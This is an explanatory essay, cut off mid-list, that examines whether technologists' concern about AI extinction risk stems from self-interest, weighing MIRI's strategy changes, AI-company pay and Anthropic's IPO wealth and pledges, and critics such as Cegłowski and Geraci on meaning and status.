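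Carey had a different objection, that people who worry about AI "can't win". Critics dismiss them as uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and accuse them of self-promotion if they are. He thought the leading figures were a healthy mixture. Bostrom began as a philosopher, Stuart Russell was a professor of AI when he became convinced of the risk during a sabbatical, and Yudkowsky had to give up his original plan.

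This complaint is fair only against someone who makes both criticisms. Many critics make just one, but Matthews came close to making both. He distrusted the computer scientists at the conference because of their profession, and he later said he had also taken the silence of mainstream computer scientists as a sign that the danger wasn't real. He could have defended this without contradiction by saying he wanted to hear from experts who hadn't built a career or a social circle around the answer, just as a patient might want the opinion of a doctor who neither operates nor gives radiation. Carey's complaint is fair against a critic who won't say which experts would satisfy him, and Wiblin developed that thought into a more general argument about whose concern could ever count.

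### What the worriers want done

If technologists take up AI risk because it requires their skills, the remedies they recommend should keep requiring those skills. MIRI is a useful test because it has worked on the subject for longer than almost anyone and has changed its mind several times. The dates and activities below come from MIRI's published history, and the right-hand column is a rough judgement about whose skills mattered most.

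| Period | Main work | Skills it mostly called for |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | Trying to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI | Programming |
| 2003–2012 | Early safety research, blog posts and conferences | Writing, organising, some research |
| 2013–2018 | Foundational problems in AI safety | Mathematics |
| 2017–2020 | A new, engineering-heavy line of safety research | Programming and mathematics |
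| 2020–2022 | Looking for better plans, publishing essays and dialogues | Writing |
| 2023 onwards | Campaigning for governments to halt development | Policy and communication |

The beginning of this history fits a programmer's wish to be needed reasonably well. Yudkowsky first assumed that a more intelligent machine would automatically be more moral, but he abandoned that belief within a few years. Soares and Yudkowsky cite this change in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* as proof that they can give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. It probably is, but the change was also comfortable for a programmer, because in his new view the world still needed someone to build the machine, and that person had to be unusually careful.

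MIRI's later changes fit the self-interest explanation much worse. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Its next chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communication would probably now take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but it was somewhat more hopeful about politics because the public and policymakers had reacted to its warnings more sensibly than it expected. One reader welcomed the decision but asked whether MIRI's staff, probably hired for their technical knowledge, could do work that needed quite different skills.

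MIRI's current proposals would put many technical people out of work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out a treaty to halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities until development can continue without risks such as human extinction. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes an international body that would enforce bans on large-scale AI training and restrict research. Checking countries' compliance would still take technical expertise, and some of MIRI's staff work on that. But some of MIRI's other work doesn't depend on programmers' skills. Its news page shows that in October 2026 it was updating a memo that collects Chinese government statements on AI governance.

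According to Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky both think that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match ours, at its current level of intelligence. They would rather people first enhanced human intelligence and left the problem to their smarter successors. This view is unflattering to their own technical skills, since it implies that those skills aren't enough to solve the problem.

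A critic can still find a motive. Someone who has failed at a problem for years may take comfort in thinking that nobody could have solved it in time, and leading a campaign can make a person feel important without any programming. Either might be true of MIRI. But neither is the explanation in Matthews's remark, and if a critic uses one motive to explain why technologists keep doing research and another to explain why they stop, the history can't count as evidence against the critic's claim.

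MIRI is one small and unusually pessimistic organisation, however, and plenty of believers, including some who work there, still favour technical research. In a footnote to Bourgon's post, a colleague argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that it should hire more people to do experiments. MIRI also kept a research programme and often sent applicants to Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon's warning. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger admitted the company had no plan yet, but he has stayed in the job. Most of the AI researchers in the conference survey that Alexander cites also wanted AI safety research to have more priority, as Fowler's results would lead us to expect.

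These people may be favouring what they can do, or they may know better than outsiders what research can achieve. Selection probably plays a part too, since researchers who lose faith in technical work tend to leave it, as MIRI largely did, and those who remain will mostly believe in it. A survey modelled on Fowler's could ask programmers, lawyers and economists who are equally worried about AI how they would divide a fixed budget between technical research and regulation. If programmers chose research and lawyers chose regulation, we would have good evidence that skills affect which remedies people prefer, though we still wouldn't know why they were worried.

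A recent letter fits the pattern less neatly. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, which is less than the halt that MIRI wants. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026) reports that the purpose was to let safety and security measures catch up. They were asking officials to do something that they couldn't do themselves by writing better software. But a slowdown would also give technical researchers more time to finish their work, so somebody who believed above all in technical research could sign the letter too.

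### When AI writes the code

A programmer who took up the cause in 2015 could imagine writing the software that saved the world. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Reducing AI risk may still take computer science, but it is much less clear that it will take many human programmers, so the belief is less flattering to them than it was.

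Human experts will still have to decide which dangers to test for and whether to trust safety research that an AI has produced, so a senior researcher could reasonably feel more important than ever. But most programmers who take AI risk seriously now usually also expect machines to surpass them at programming within a few years. The wish to have decisive skills may have drawn people to that view in 2015, but it is hard to see how it would do so today.

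The change may also have given programmers a new reason to support a slowdown, since it could protect their work. This can't explain much of MIRI's change of approach, because MIRI had lost faith in its research by 2020 and turned to campaigning in 2023, when AI wrote far less of the industry's code. It could have influenced the employees who signed the 2026 letter, who were asking to slow a technology that had already taken over much of their own job, but we can't tell how much from their signatures or the date.

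## Whether the cause keeps altruists in well-paid technology jobs

The second claim in the charge is that AI risk lets an altruistic programmer keep a well-paid technology job that she might otherwise feel obliged to leave. An anonymous critic, otherwise sympathetic to effective altruism, found this suspiciously convenient and wrote that some effective altruists would be warning about the threat of tubers if the trendy jobs had been in potato farming.

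A technologist's belief in AI risk protects her income only if she would otherwise have left her job. If she earns $200,000 and gives away a tenth, she keeps $180,000 whether the donation goes to fighting malaria or reducing AI risk. But if she would otherwise have taken a charity job paying $70,000, the belief is worth $110,000 a year to her. So we need to know how many worried technologists were likely to take such a job.

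### Earning to give came first

A commenter under Wiblin's 2015 post recalled an early answer to the charge from Jeff Kaufman, a programmer active in effective altruism, who argued that the money in computer science was in ordinary companies, not AI research. A computer science major who wanted "profit and glory" would therefore do better to believe in earning to give than to believe that research would save the world. Earning to give already justified keeping a well-paid job, whichever cause received the donations, so nobody needed to believe in AI risk to justify one.

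The movement's best-known example worked in finance, not in AI or any other area of technology. Vice's *Effective Altruism Says You Can Save the Future by Making Money* reports that Matt Wage turned down a place on Oxford's philosophy doctorate for a six-figure job on Wall Street. He reasoned that a philosopher who donated generously might save a hundred children over a career, while a trader who gave half his pay to a charity such as the Against Malaria Foundation might save hundreds within a year or two.

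Another commenter thought that Matthews should have written "math and philosophy" instead of computer science. That would have made the charge about income more plausible, because philosophers' other options usually pay much less than programmers'. In 2015 a philosopher could have gotten a raise by taking an AI safety job that would have been a pay cut for an engineer at Google.

The commenter who passed on Kaufman's point noticed that it shifts the suspicion from AI risk to earning to give, which may itself be a comfortable story that well-paid people tell themselves. How much of their income they keep is some evidence about this. One effective altruist who had worked at Google said that he donated around 20% of his income and could probably have given nearly twice as much, and that most of the other effective altruists there also gave less than they could. Another donor gave 50% and didn't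 see why this should be unusual. On $300,000 a year, the first would keep $240,000 before tax and the second $150,000. Both could live comfortably on that, whether they donated to AI safety or to malaria charities.

In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism*, Kaufman asked what people who donate to AI risk would be doing if they had never heard of effective altruism. He thought they would probably spend the money on themselves, as most people do, so most AI-risk donations came from people giving more than before. If he is right, these donors have less money because they joined the movement. But his question was about the effect of the whole movement. To learn the effect of believing in AI risk, we would have to compare these donors with members who had the same jobs but cared most about another cause.

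The earning-to-give defence also has a weakness. The movement's careers advice is now generally that people do more good by working directly on a problem than by donating, if they can find a job they would be good at. An engineer who accepts this can no longer justify her salary just by giving some of it away. In a later post, Kaufman wondered why so many programmers who wanted to do direct work were still earning to give. He raised the possibility that no job offered both good pay and work on poverty, though OpenAI might offer the first and GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, might offer the second.

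That is close to the critics' point. An engineer probably has to take a pay cut if she decides that global poverty matters most and that she should work on it directly, but she may not have to if she decides that AI risk matters most.

### How the pay changed

Around 2010, the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had an informal network that helped supporters find well-paid jobs so that they could donate to it. One reader joked, or half joked, that people might apply to the institute's programme just to get into the Silicon Valley job market. The high salaries were in ordinary technology jobs, and the institute needed donations from people who earned them.

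Companies trying to build very capable AI weren't an obvious route to wealth either. The writer Jasmine Sun, in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, said that DeepMind struggled to find investors early on because it had no product or business plan. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund backed it out of personal conviction, while his colleague Peter Thiel thought the idea was crazy. Salary would have been an unlikely reason for a programmer to take up AI risk at that time.

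By 2018 this was changing. In reply to Kaufman's question about programmers, a reader cited a New York Times story from that April as evidence that at least some people at OpenAI were making a lot of money. The jobs now pay far more than most altruists could earn elsewhere, even without shares. The table compares pay for safety research at Anthropic, including the range in its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), with pay for capabilities research, which makes models more powerful.

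| Notice | Type of work | Listed | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety (alignment science) | January 2026 | $315,000–340,000 |
| Anthropic | Capabilities (pretraining) | January 2026 | $340,000–425,000 |
| Anthropic | Safety (alignment science) | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Capabilities (pretraining) | June 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |

The January figures are base pay, with shares on top. The two capabilities notices may describe somewhat different jobs, so the table isn't good evidence of how quickly pay rose. It does suggest that a researcher who moves from capabilities to safety at the same company might give up some salary, especially at the top of the range, but still earn a very high income. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the $150,000 that Alexander gave for a doctor in 2015.

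Safety nonprofits, government AI institutes and global health charities generally pay lower salaries, and they couldn't match these offers even if they paid the same, because they have no shares to give their staff. Sun says independent work in research, policy and journalism pays less than work at the AI companies, and she has watched many independent writers and policy advocates leave for those companies.

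The claim about income is very weak against people who took up AI risk around 2010 and much stronger against people who take it up today. An altruist can now do what she considers the most important work in the world and earn more than most surgeons. But she doesn't need to believe in AI risk to get the money, because the same company will hire her for capabilities research at the same pay or more. The belief can instead give her a reason to think that the well-paid job is also the right one.

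### Two beliefs that money affects differently

Somebody who takes a job like this usually holds two beliefs that are easy to run together:

- The risk is serious.
- The best response is for me to work at a company building AI.

A person can accept the first and reject the second, as MIRI's leaders do. Other people who worry about AI risk work at nonprofits or in government, or earn to give in jobs unrelated to AI.

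Money is much more likely to bias the second belief, partly because the salary depends on it. A safety researcher at Anthropic who raises her estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% can keep her job, and may even feel that it matters more. But if she concludes that working there does more harm than good, she has to resign or stay and feel bad about it.

The second belief is also harder to check. To know whether she is doing good, she would have to know what the company would have done without her, what its competitors would have done if it had moved more slowly, and whether it will listen to her when safety becomes expensive. She will never observe the first two. The psychological research discussed earlier suggests that people can most easily believe what they want when the evidence is ambiguous. She can compare her conclusions about the general arguments for AI risk with those of other people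 who have studied them, but hardly anyone else can assess how much influence she has over her employer.

Money could even strengthen a technologist's belief that her company makes AI safer while weakening her belief that AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, and who is getting rich by helping to build it, is in an uncomfortable position. She could relieve the discomfort by deciding that the company is making AI safer, or that the danger is smaller than she used to think. In the second case her pay would be making her less worried about AI risk, whereas the charge is that self-interest makes technologists more worried.

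Some people in the field plan for this problem. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey, a safety researcher considering a job at a leading AI company, suspected that most people who join such companies believe the incentives won't affect them, and that he would be affected too. He promised himself and several people close to him that if he took such a job, he would donate everything it paid him beyond what he would have earned elsewhere. This would remove most of the personal financial benefit, but he could still be swayed by interesting colleagues and by how much he could give away.

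### What AI company staff tell themselves

Sun held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies, some of them friends, about how they expected AI to affect the world. When she asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who got Bs at school, most said they had no idea. They expected AI to displace workers on a huge scale within a few years. She also says it isn't uncommon for researchers at these companies to put the chance that AI kills everybody at around 10%.

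She then asked why they were building it. She thinks the more common answer was hope. They believed that if AI went well, it would end disease and make almost everything cheap, which was worth some danger and disruption. Many also thought that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would carry on, so a worried researcher might as well be there to make the product safer. Sun's version of this reasoning ends with "I might as well get my bag", meaning the money.

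This fits the second belief being partly financial, but Sun also describes belief shaping people's financial choices, which the charge doesn't anticipate. Some young workers joined AI companies because they feared a "permanent underclass" of people who own no share in AI once human labour has lost its value. They believed in AI's power before they were paid to work on it, and that belief made the shares seem more necessary. Sun says the phrase is partly an edgy joke, but she has heard enough people explain their career choices in these terms to take it somewhat seriously. Their fear is about jobs and inequality, though, so it doesn't explain why anyone would believe in extinction, which shares wouldn't protect them from.

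These were informal conversations, and Sun doesn't say how many people gave each answer. The conversations are good evidence that some staff reason like this, but weaker evidence about how many do.

Critics doubt that "somebody else will build it" can justify taking part. The writer Cal Newport, quoted in *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*, argues that if AI companies really think their systems might wipe out our species, every reasonable ethical system would require them to stop immediately. If he is right, people who believe in the risk and keep building are behaving badly. That wouldn't show they are lying about the risk, since people often act against their own beliefs.

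Effective altruists have long made this reply. Defenders of Matt Wage said that if he hadn't taken the Wall Street job, somebody less concerned about poor children would have. The argument is weaker for the most sought-after AI researchers. Sun mentions companies offering packages of $100 million to lure a single researcher from a competitor, and a company wouldn't pay that if the next candidate were just as good. Such a researcher probably speeds up AI by joining. A junior engineer who is easy to replace can more plausibly say that her joining doesn't speed up AI, but in that case it also does little for safety.

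The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that people who feared AI ended up building the thing they feared. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned unreliable text generators into useful assistants that companies could sell. A small group of effective altruists worked out early how predictably language models improve as they get bigger, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. While Amodei was at OpenAI, he pushed to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer on one much larger model, although many colleagues were sceptical and some wanted to scale up more gradually.

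He compares them unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb and at first kept his findings quiet. Szilard pressed the US government to build the bomb only when it seemed that Germany was doing so. In henryaj's view, it isn't clear that anyone else was about to spend millions on training language models when the worried people started. He admits it might all have happened anyway.

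If this history is right, it counts against the second belief, since people who joined AI companies to reduce the danger may have brought it closer. But it is poor evidence that money misled them. Most of these events happened before Anthropic existed, when nobody could have known what its shares would be worth. Clever people can also make this mistake because they are overconfident or love the work. We still can't say whether it was a mistake, so a researcher today who wants to believe that her job is helping will find it easy to do so.

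### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic has greatly increased the money at stake in this question. On November 18, 2026, it priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised but not yet issued. Employees held an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 people (Fore 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*). An average holding of that size is more than 100 years' pay at the midpoint of the March salary range for alignment science.

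The average is misleading because early employees hold much more than recent ones. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, including 600 with more than $100 million. At least 2,500 others would have had less than $10 million, though nearly all of them were millionaires on paper.

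Most of this wealth comes from options, which give staff the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees held about 1.8 billion of them, at an average price of $2.91. Somebody with 100,000 options at that price could pay $291,000 for shares worth $8.3 million. Sums this large could affect almost anyone's judgment, including that of people who are sure they don't care about money.

Anthropic doesn't pay people for thinking that AI is dangerous. A salesman who never thinks about extinction gains just as much from a rise in the share price as a safety researcher with the same number of shares. The company also had little reason to dwell on the danger in front of investors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the document it had to file before selling shares mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". In his reading,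 the core of the business plan was to use AI to build better AI, which Anthropic said it had to do or lose to its competitors. A shareholder who wants the price to rise has a reason to hope that this plan succeeds and to think it reasonably safe. So the shares mainly encourage employees to believe in the company's plan, and they may weaken the belief that AI is dangerous.

#### The founders' pledges

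Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he worried that AI would concentrate wealth enough to "break society". Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders together held about 1.69 billion shares. At $83 each, the shares were worth about $140 billion and the pledges $112 billion.

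In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided when to give the money, or to whom. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year, so it would be unfair to read too much into the delay. But the seven have already realised nearly $2 billion from the sale, according to *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (EconoTimes, 2026), and what they do with that money may give an early indication of whether they intend to keep their pledges.

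Even if the founders keep their pledges in full, each would still have about $4 billion, which is easily enough to affect a person's judgment, so the pledges don't remove the personal interest. The pledges also needn't reduce the founders' power much. Together, the founders control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, and Sataua says each can keep a say in how to use it after giving away as much as 98% of their own shares. However, a separate trust chooses most of the board.

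The pledges count against the simplest version of the charge, that the founders talk about AI risk to fund their own luxuries. They are much weaker evidence that money has no influence on the founders, because a person can want money in order to give it away. A founder who is earning to give and hopes to put $16 billion into curing diseases has as much reason to want Anthropic to grow as one who hopes to spend the money on himself, and he can feel much better about wanting it.

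The same is true of the staff. About half take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they donate, at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in shares. That is a little under a tenth of what employees hold, although some have presumably pledged far more than a tenth and others nothing. Including the company's matching shares and a charitable fund it set up, but not the founders' pledges, the total was about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95. Each dollar on the share price was therefore worth about $1.6 billion to charity.

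An altruistic employee who wonders whether Anthropic should slow down must now also consider the charities that would lose money if it did. She could give away every share she owns and still be biased in favour of the company. Bailey's promise to donate his extra pay has the same limitation, because it stops him from profiting but gives him a new reason to think the job does good.

### People who gave up money

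Some people have acted against their financial interests, and these cases are better evidence than pledges because the cost was real or seemed real at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company. After Vox reported in May 2024 on the promises OpenAI wanted from departing staff, the company said it wouldn't take back shares that former employees had already earned. Kokotajlo's choice is no less impressive for this, because he couldn't have known it would happen.

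Kokotajlo still thought the risk was serious when he no longer thought he should work at OpenAI, and he was willing to lose his shares to say so. If the shares had been the main reason for his worry, we would expect him to have kept quiet or become less worried.

Geoffrey Hinton is a weaker example. He was 75 when he left Google and had sold it his company ten years earlier, so he didn't need the salary and might have retired soon anyway. He did sacrifice something else by warning people about a technology he had spent his life developing. His case shows that an expert with little to gain financially can be very worried. We can infer less from it about how a 28-year-old with a mortgage and unsold shares will reason.

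Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic about two months before it went public, is closer to that position. Other people may have turned down jobs at AI companies because they thought working there was wrong, but we rarely hear about them because the press seldom reports declined job offers.

Kokotajlo's case is enough to refute a critic who says that technologists worry about AI only for the money. But the charge is that they worry "largely" for the money, and to test that we would need to know how common people like him are. Even if ten employees had walked away from fortunes at Anthropic, they would be one in 530 of its staff. The rest might have stayed for the money, or because they sincerely and correctly thought they were helping. The examples on the other side don't show how common such people are either. A friend told Sun that about half of her group of PhD students at Berkeley had decided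 to finish early and join AI companies, but this is one group at one university, and Sun doesn't say how worried any of them were about AI.

Anthropic's rapid growth makes a better test possible. When a company's valuation jumps, people hired shortly before the jump get much cheaper options than people hired into the same jobs shortly after. The two groups should have similar views when they arrive, but the earlier group will become much richer. A few years later, researchers could ask both groups how dangerous AI is and whether working at Anthropic is the best way to reduce the danger. If the richer employees were more convinced that they should be working there, but no more worried about AI, we would have good reason to think that money had affected their views about working at Anthropic but not their views about the danger.

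## Whether the cause supplies meaning and status

Critics say technologists take up AI risk partly because it gives them meaning and status. A safety researcher who gave away all her Anthropic shares could still believe she was helping to save humanity, and her friends could still admire her for that work.

Meaning and status don't always come together. A programmer who tells nobody that she believes AI is dangerous may still feel that the belief gives her life a purpose. If she tells people who agree with her, they may respect her for it. Other people may see her as a crank or an expert, depending largely on the year. Meaning, status among believers and status in the wider world have changed in different ways since the days when the subject invited ridicule.

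### Cegłowski's outside argument

Maciej Cegłowski made this part of the charge in his 2016 talk, published on his website, Idle Words. He asked his audience to imagine that strangers in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. One response is to examine their arguments, which he calls the inside view, and after an hour they may have answered every question. Another is to take the outside view, ignoring the arguments and looking at the people, who live in a remote compound, speak in unison and look like a cult however good their case sounds.

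Cegłowski's distrust of persuasive arguments comes partly from experience. As a young man in Vermont, he used to listen to a radio show about fringe theories while driving home at night, and he sometimes pulled over, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also credits his distrust to an essay by Scott Alexander, who had noticed that he found one crackpot history after another convincing, even though they contradicted each other.

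Cegłowski, looking at AI risk from the outside, saw grandiosity. Bostrom had measured the happiness at stake in teardrops of joy, enough to refill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski thought this was a heavy burden to put on a twenty-year-old developer, because if the stakes are that large, no other problem is worth anyone's time. He had heard similar reasoning under communism, where saving the world was supposed to come first and ordinary comforts later.

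He also likened the worry about AI to a religion that atheists could join. Its followers don't believe in God, but they imagine building one, which will be kind or devilish depending on how well they program it. In his description, they believe that the end is near and everyone must act now, and they need money. He counted four ways a superintelligence might offer immortality. He said his industry was "full of rich dudes who think they are Batman" and that nobody wanted to be Robin. He compared the movement's ethics to those of a comic book, in which a few lone heroes save the world by being clever.

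The promise of immortality is a poor explanation for worry about AI risk. People who hope to live forever have a motive to believe that AI will become enormously powerful, but also that it will be friendly. It would suit them better to think that AI is safe and that companies should build it quickly. The appeal of being a hero, however, does require a danger to save people from.

Several of Cegłowski's technical objections haven't held up. He said that an AI would begin on a server and could get what it wanted only by talking to people, like Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. AI systems now operate other computers directly. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of its model Mythos because it was so good at hacking, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, and let selected companies use it first to develop defences. Cegłowski also expected an AI to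 need a childhood, possibly decades long, but companies now train new models in months. He was right that progress was coming from huge amounts of data and fairly simple neural networks. But he thought that nothing in such systems could be repeatedly improved except by retraining them, and AI now does a growing share of the work of training its successors.

Some of his other objections still stand, such as his complaint that nobody can define general intelligence. He also asked how people who can't build a secure webcam could program ethics into a machine when they might get only one chance, but that sounds more like a reason to worry than an objection.

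His argument about motives doesn't depend on any of this. A belief can be thrilling whether or not it is true, and he said that the outside view should make people hesitate even if the case for superintelligence persuaded them. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* still recommended the talk in June 2026. Only one of the attractions he described has clearly faded. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about and no experiment could test it. Researchers now run experiments on AI systems every day, so people drawn to the subject by the freedom to theorise have much less of it.

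### Meaning

One former believer, whose fields were mathematics and computer science, had thought that AI safety work would suit her. In a post on effective altruism's main online forum, she wrote that her skills already brought her wealth, fun, respect and power. "The only thing left for me to desire is cosmic significance", she wrote, and work on extinction risks offered that. If AI risk were real, her work might make the difference between a lifeless universe and one full of happiness. She called this "fertile ground for motivated reasoning".

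It was one of three things that made her distrust her belief. Another was the effect of language. She had been thinking of self-driving cars as if they had intentions, and when she renamed them "pre-driven" cars, which do whatever their manufacturer built them to do, she stopped finding any argument for AI risk convincing. The third was how people choose numbers. They readily write 10 to some enormous power for the number of people who might one day live, but a probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point seems absurdly small to them, so they pick a bigger one.

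Her testimony is better evidence than a critic's guess, because she had held the belief herself and the admission wasn't flattering. But she was explaining a belief she had already given up, and Kunda's work suggests that people don't notice when their wishes influence their reasoning. We also can't tell how much each of the three causes contributed. Even after she noticed the bias, she didn't know how far to correct for it. In a rough draft she tried to defend the view that AI safety work has less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective, which is extraordinary confidence about a technology that was still changing.

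Her explanation also fits other causes. Anyone who prevents a pandemic or a nuclear war that would have ended humanity has as much cosmic significance as someone who prevents an AI catastrophe. A wish for significance may explain why a comfortable person looks for a cause this large, but not why they choose AI, unless they choose according to their skills.

#### The resemblance to religion

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, compared AI with religion several years before Cegłowski did, and more carefully. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds that popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil share the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise the parallel. These AI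 writers divide the world into mind and body, and they feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and then die. They expect a glorious new world of computation, which people will enter by uploading their minds into machines. Geraci thinks that such beliefs function partly as a religion, giving people purpose, community and a sense of transcendence.

This is decent evidence that ideas about superintelligent machines can supply meaning. But Moravec and Kurzweil expected paradise, while the people accused of self-interest here fear that nobody will survive. Geraci's explanation is also more about culture than personal gain. He thinks that Buddhist and Shinto ideas led Japan to see robots differently, and that Western authors borrowed a story already familiar in their culture. Westerners who don't work in technology grew up with that story too.

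Scholars disagree about whether the label fits. Geraci (2020), in *A Hydra-Logical Approach*, reports that Boris Rähme prefers the term "ideology" for transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

A prediction's resemblance to religious belief doesn't show whether it is true. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* puts the fear of superintelligence beside a list of dates on which people expected an apocalypse. The list is a fair warning that people predict the end too readily, but it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

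Cegłowski's talk opens with an example of a better test. Before the first atomic bomb was detonated in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The fear sounds biblical, but Cegłowski calls it legitimate. Physicists at Los Alamos settled the question by calculating whether the reaction could sustain itself, without considering the psychology of whoever had raised it.

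#### Despair and its consolations

If people believe in AI risk because it makes them feel like heroes, they should get some pleasure from it. Wiblin wrote in 2015 that mostly they didn't. The early worriers he knew felt powerless, because nobody knew how to solve the problem or whether a solution existed. Many people who read the arguments became anxious and despondent, and he said this was still happening.

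Critics can answer that gloomy beliefs may still be gratifying. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) borrows the technology historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have instead of the real agonies of the present. A rogue superintelligence is a more exciting problem to work on than a housing shortage. People can also feel fear and purpose together, as many do in wartime. So Wiblin's anxious readers might still have found the belief rewarding.

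Some gloomy beliefs are much more gratifying than others, though. To feel that her work matters, a person has to think both that the danger is serious and that effort can reduce it. Suppose she thinks that she and her colleagues can halve the odds of a catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe without their work | Chance with their work | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
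| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

For someone who wants to matter, the most rewarding belief would be that the outcome is still open. The 10% risk that Jasmine Sun often heard from AI researchers leaves them plenty to be proud of. MIRI's leaders have lost hope of a technical solution in time, which is a much less rewarding view.

The evidence on how believers feel is weak. An anthropologist who observed LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, described how a user posted a thought experiment there in 2010, later known as Roko's basilisk, arguing that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and hadn't helped create it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. If so, they were frightened by one peculiar argument, and many of the forum's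 readers didn't do AI safety work. The same anthropologist attended a conference of about 60 transhumanists and concluded that anxiety about the present lay behind their optimism too.

She observed discussions and didn't measure anyone's wellbeing. We can't tell from her work or Wiblin's recollections whether AI safety workers are more distressed than similar people in other jobs, or whether they find more purpose in what they do. Even a good survey would be prone to selection bias, because people who despaired may have already left the field.

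The cause probably supplies less meaning than it once did in one way and more in another. An early believer could think of herself as one of the very few people who had noticed the danger. Thousands of researchers now share the worry, so holding it no longer makes anyone so unusual. But the early believer usually had nothing useful to do about the danger, while a researcher today has real systems to study and colleagues to help her.

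### Standing among believers

Cegłowski said that AI risk "incentivizes crazy". In his view, people with more outlandish ideas earned more credibility among other enthusiasts, because they seemed to have the courage to follow an argument to its conclusion. If he was right, we should expect extreme conclusions to spread within the group whether or not they were sound.

He offered little evidence. His main example was Kurzweil, who expects to live forever and had a job at Google, but Kurzweil is an optimist and Google isn't a community of people who fear AI. Roko's basilisk is a counterexample, because the idea was extremely outlandish and the forum's founder responded with a public rebuke.

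A group that rewards belief would probably also punish doubters. The former believer who had wanted cosmic significance posted her doubts where effective altruists would read them, and the readers who replied thanked her and asked for her other arguments. But a handful of friendly comments can't show how the movement would treat a doubter who depended on it for a job.

Status may influence beliefs less obviously, through whom people trust. Another forum user who had asked many effective altruists why they thought AI was such a serious threat said that one of the first answers was usually some version of "a lot of smart people are very worried about it". Relying on those people is sensible for somebody who can't assess the arguments herself, but she may also hope to work for them, which makes it awkward to conclude that they are wrong. This resembles Matthews's complaint that people at the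 conference had persuaded one another.

When few people took AI risk seriously, doing so could make a person seem unusually brave or clear-headed. That works less well now that so many effective altruists give the cause high priority. Believing may still be necessary for acceptance, but admiration presumably goes to people who do something difficult for the cause, such as Kokotajlo, who risked his shares.

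### Standing in the wider world

Worrying about AI risk was a poor way for early believers to win the respect of strangers. Cegłowski warned his audience against becoming "an AI weenie". He compared believers in Silicon Valley to nine-year-olds in a tent who shine a torch at themselves and mistake their own shadows for a monster. Defenders can reasonably say that people don't usually adopt a belief for prestige when it exposes them to ridicule.

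Ridicule wasn't the only response, however. Cegłowski himself listed Hawking, Musk and a "whole raft" of investors among the people who found the argument persuasive. And Geraci had already argued that grand visions of AI brought rewards. Geraci (2010), in *Apocalyptic AI*, a book published in the same year as his article, contends that they promote public and private funding for robotics and AI. The article gives examples:

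- Congress invited Kurzweil to speak when it was considering a national nanotechnology programme. It went on to double its spending on nanotechnology research, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others.
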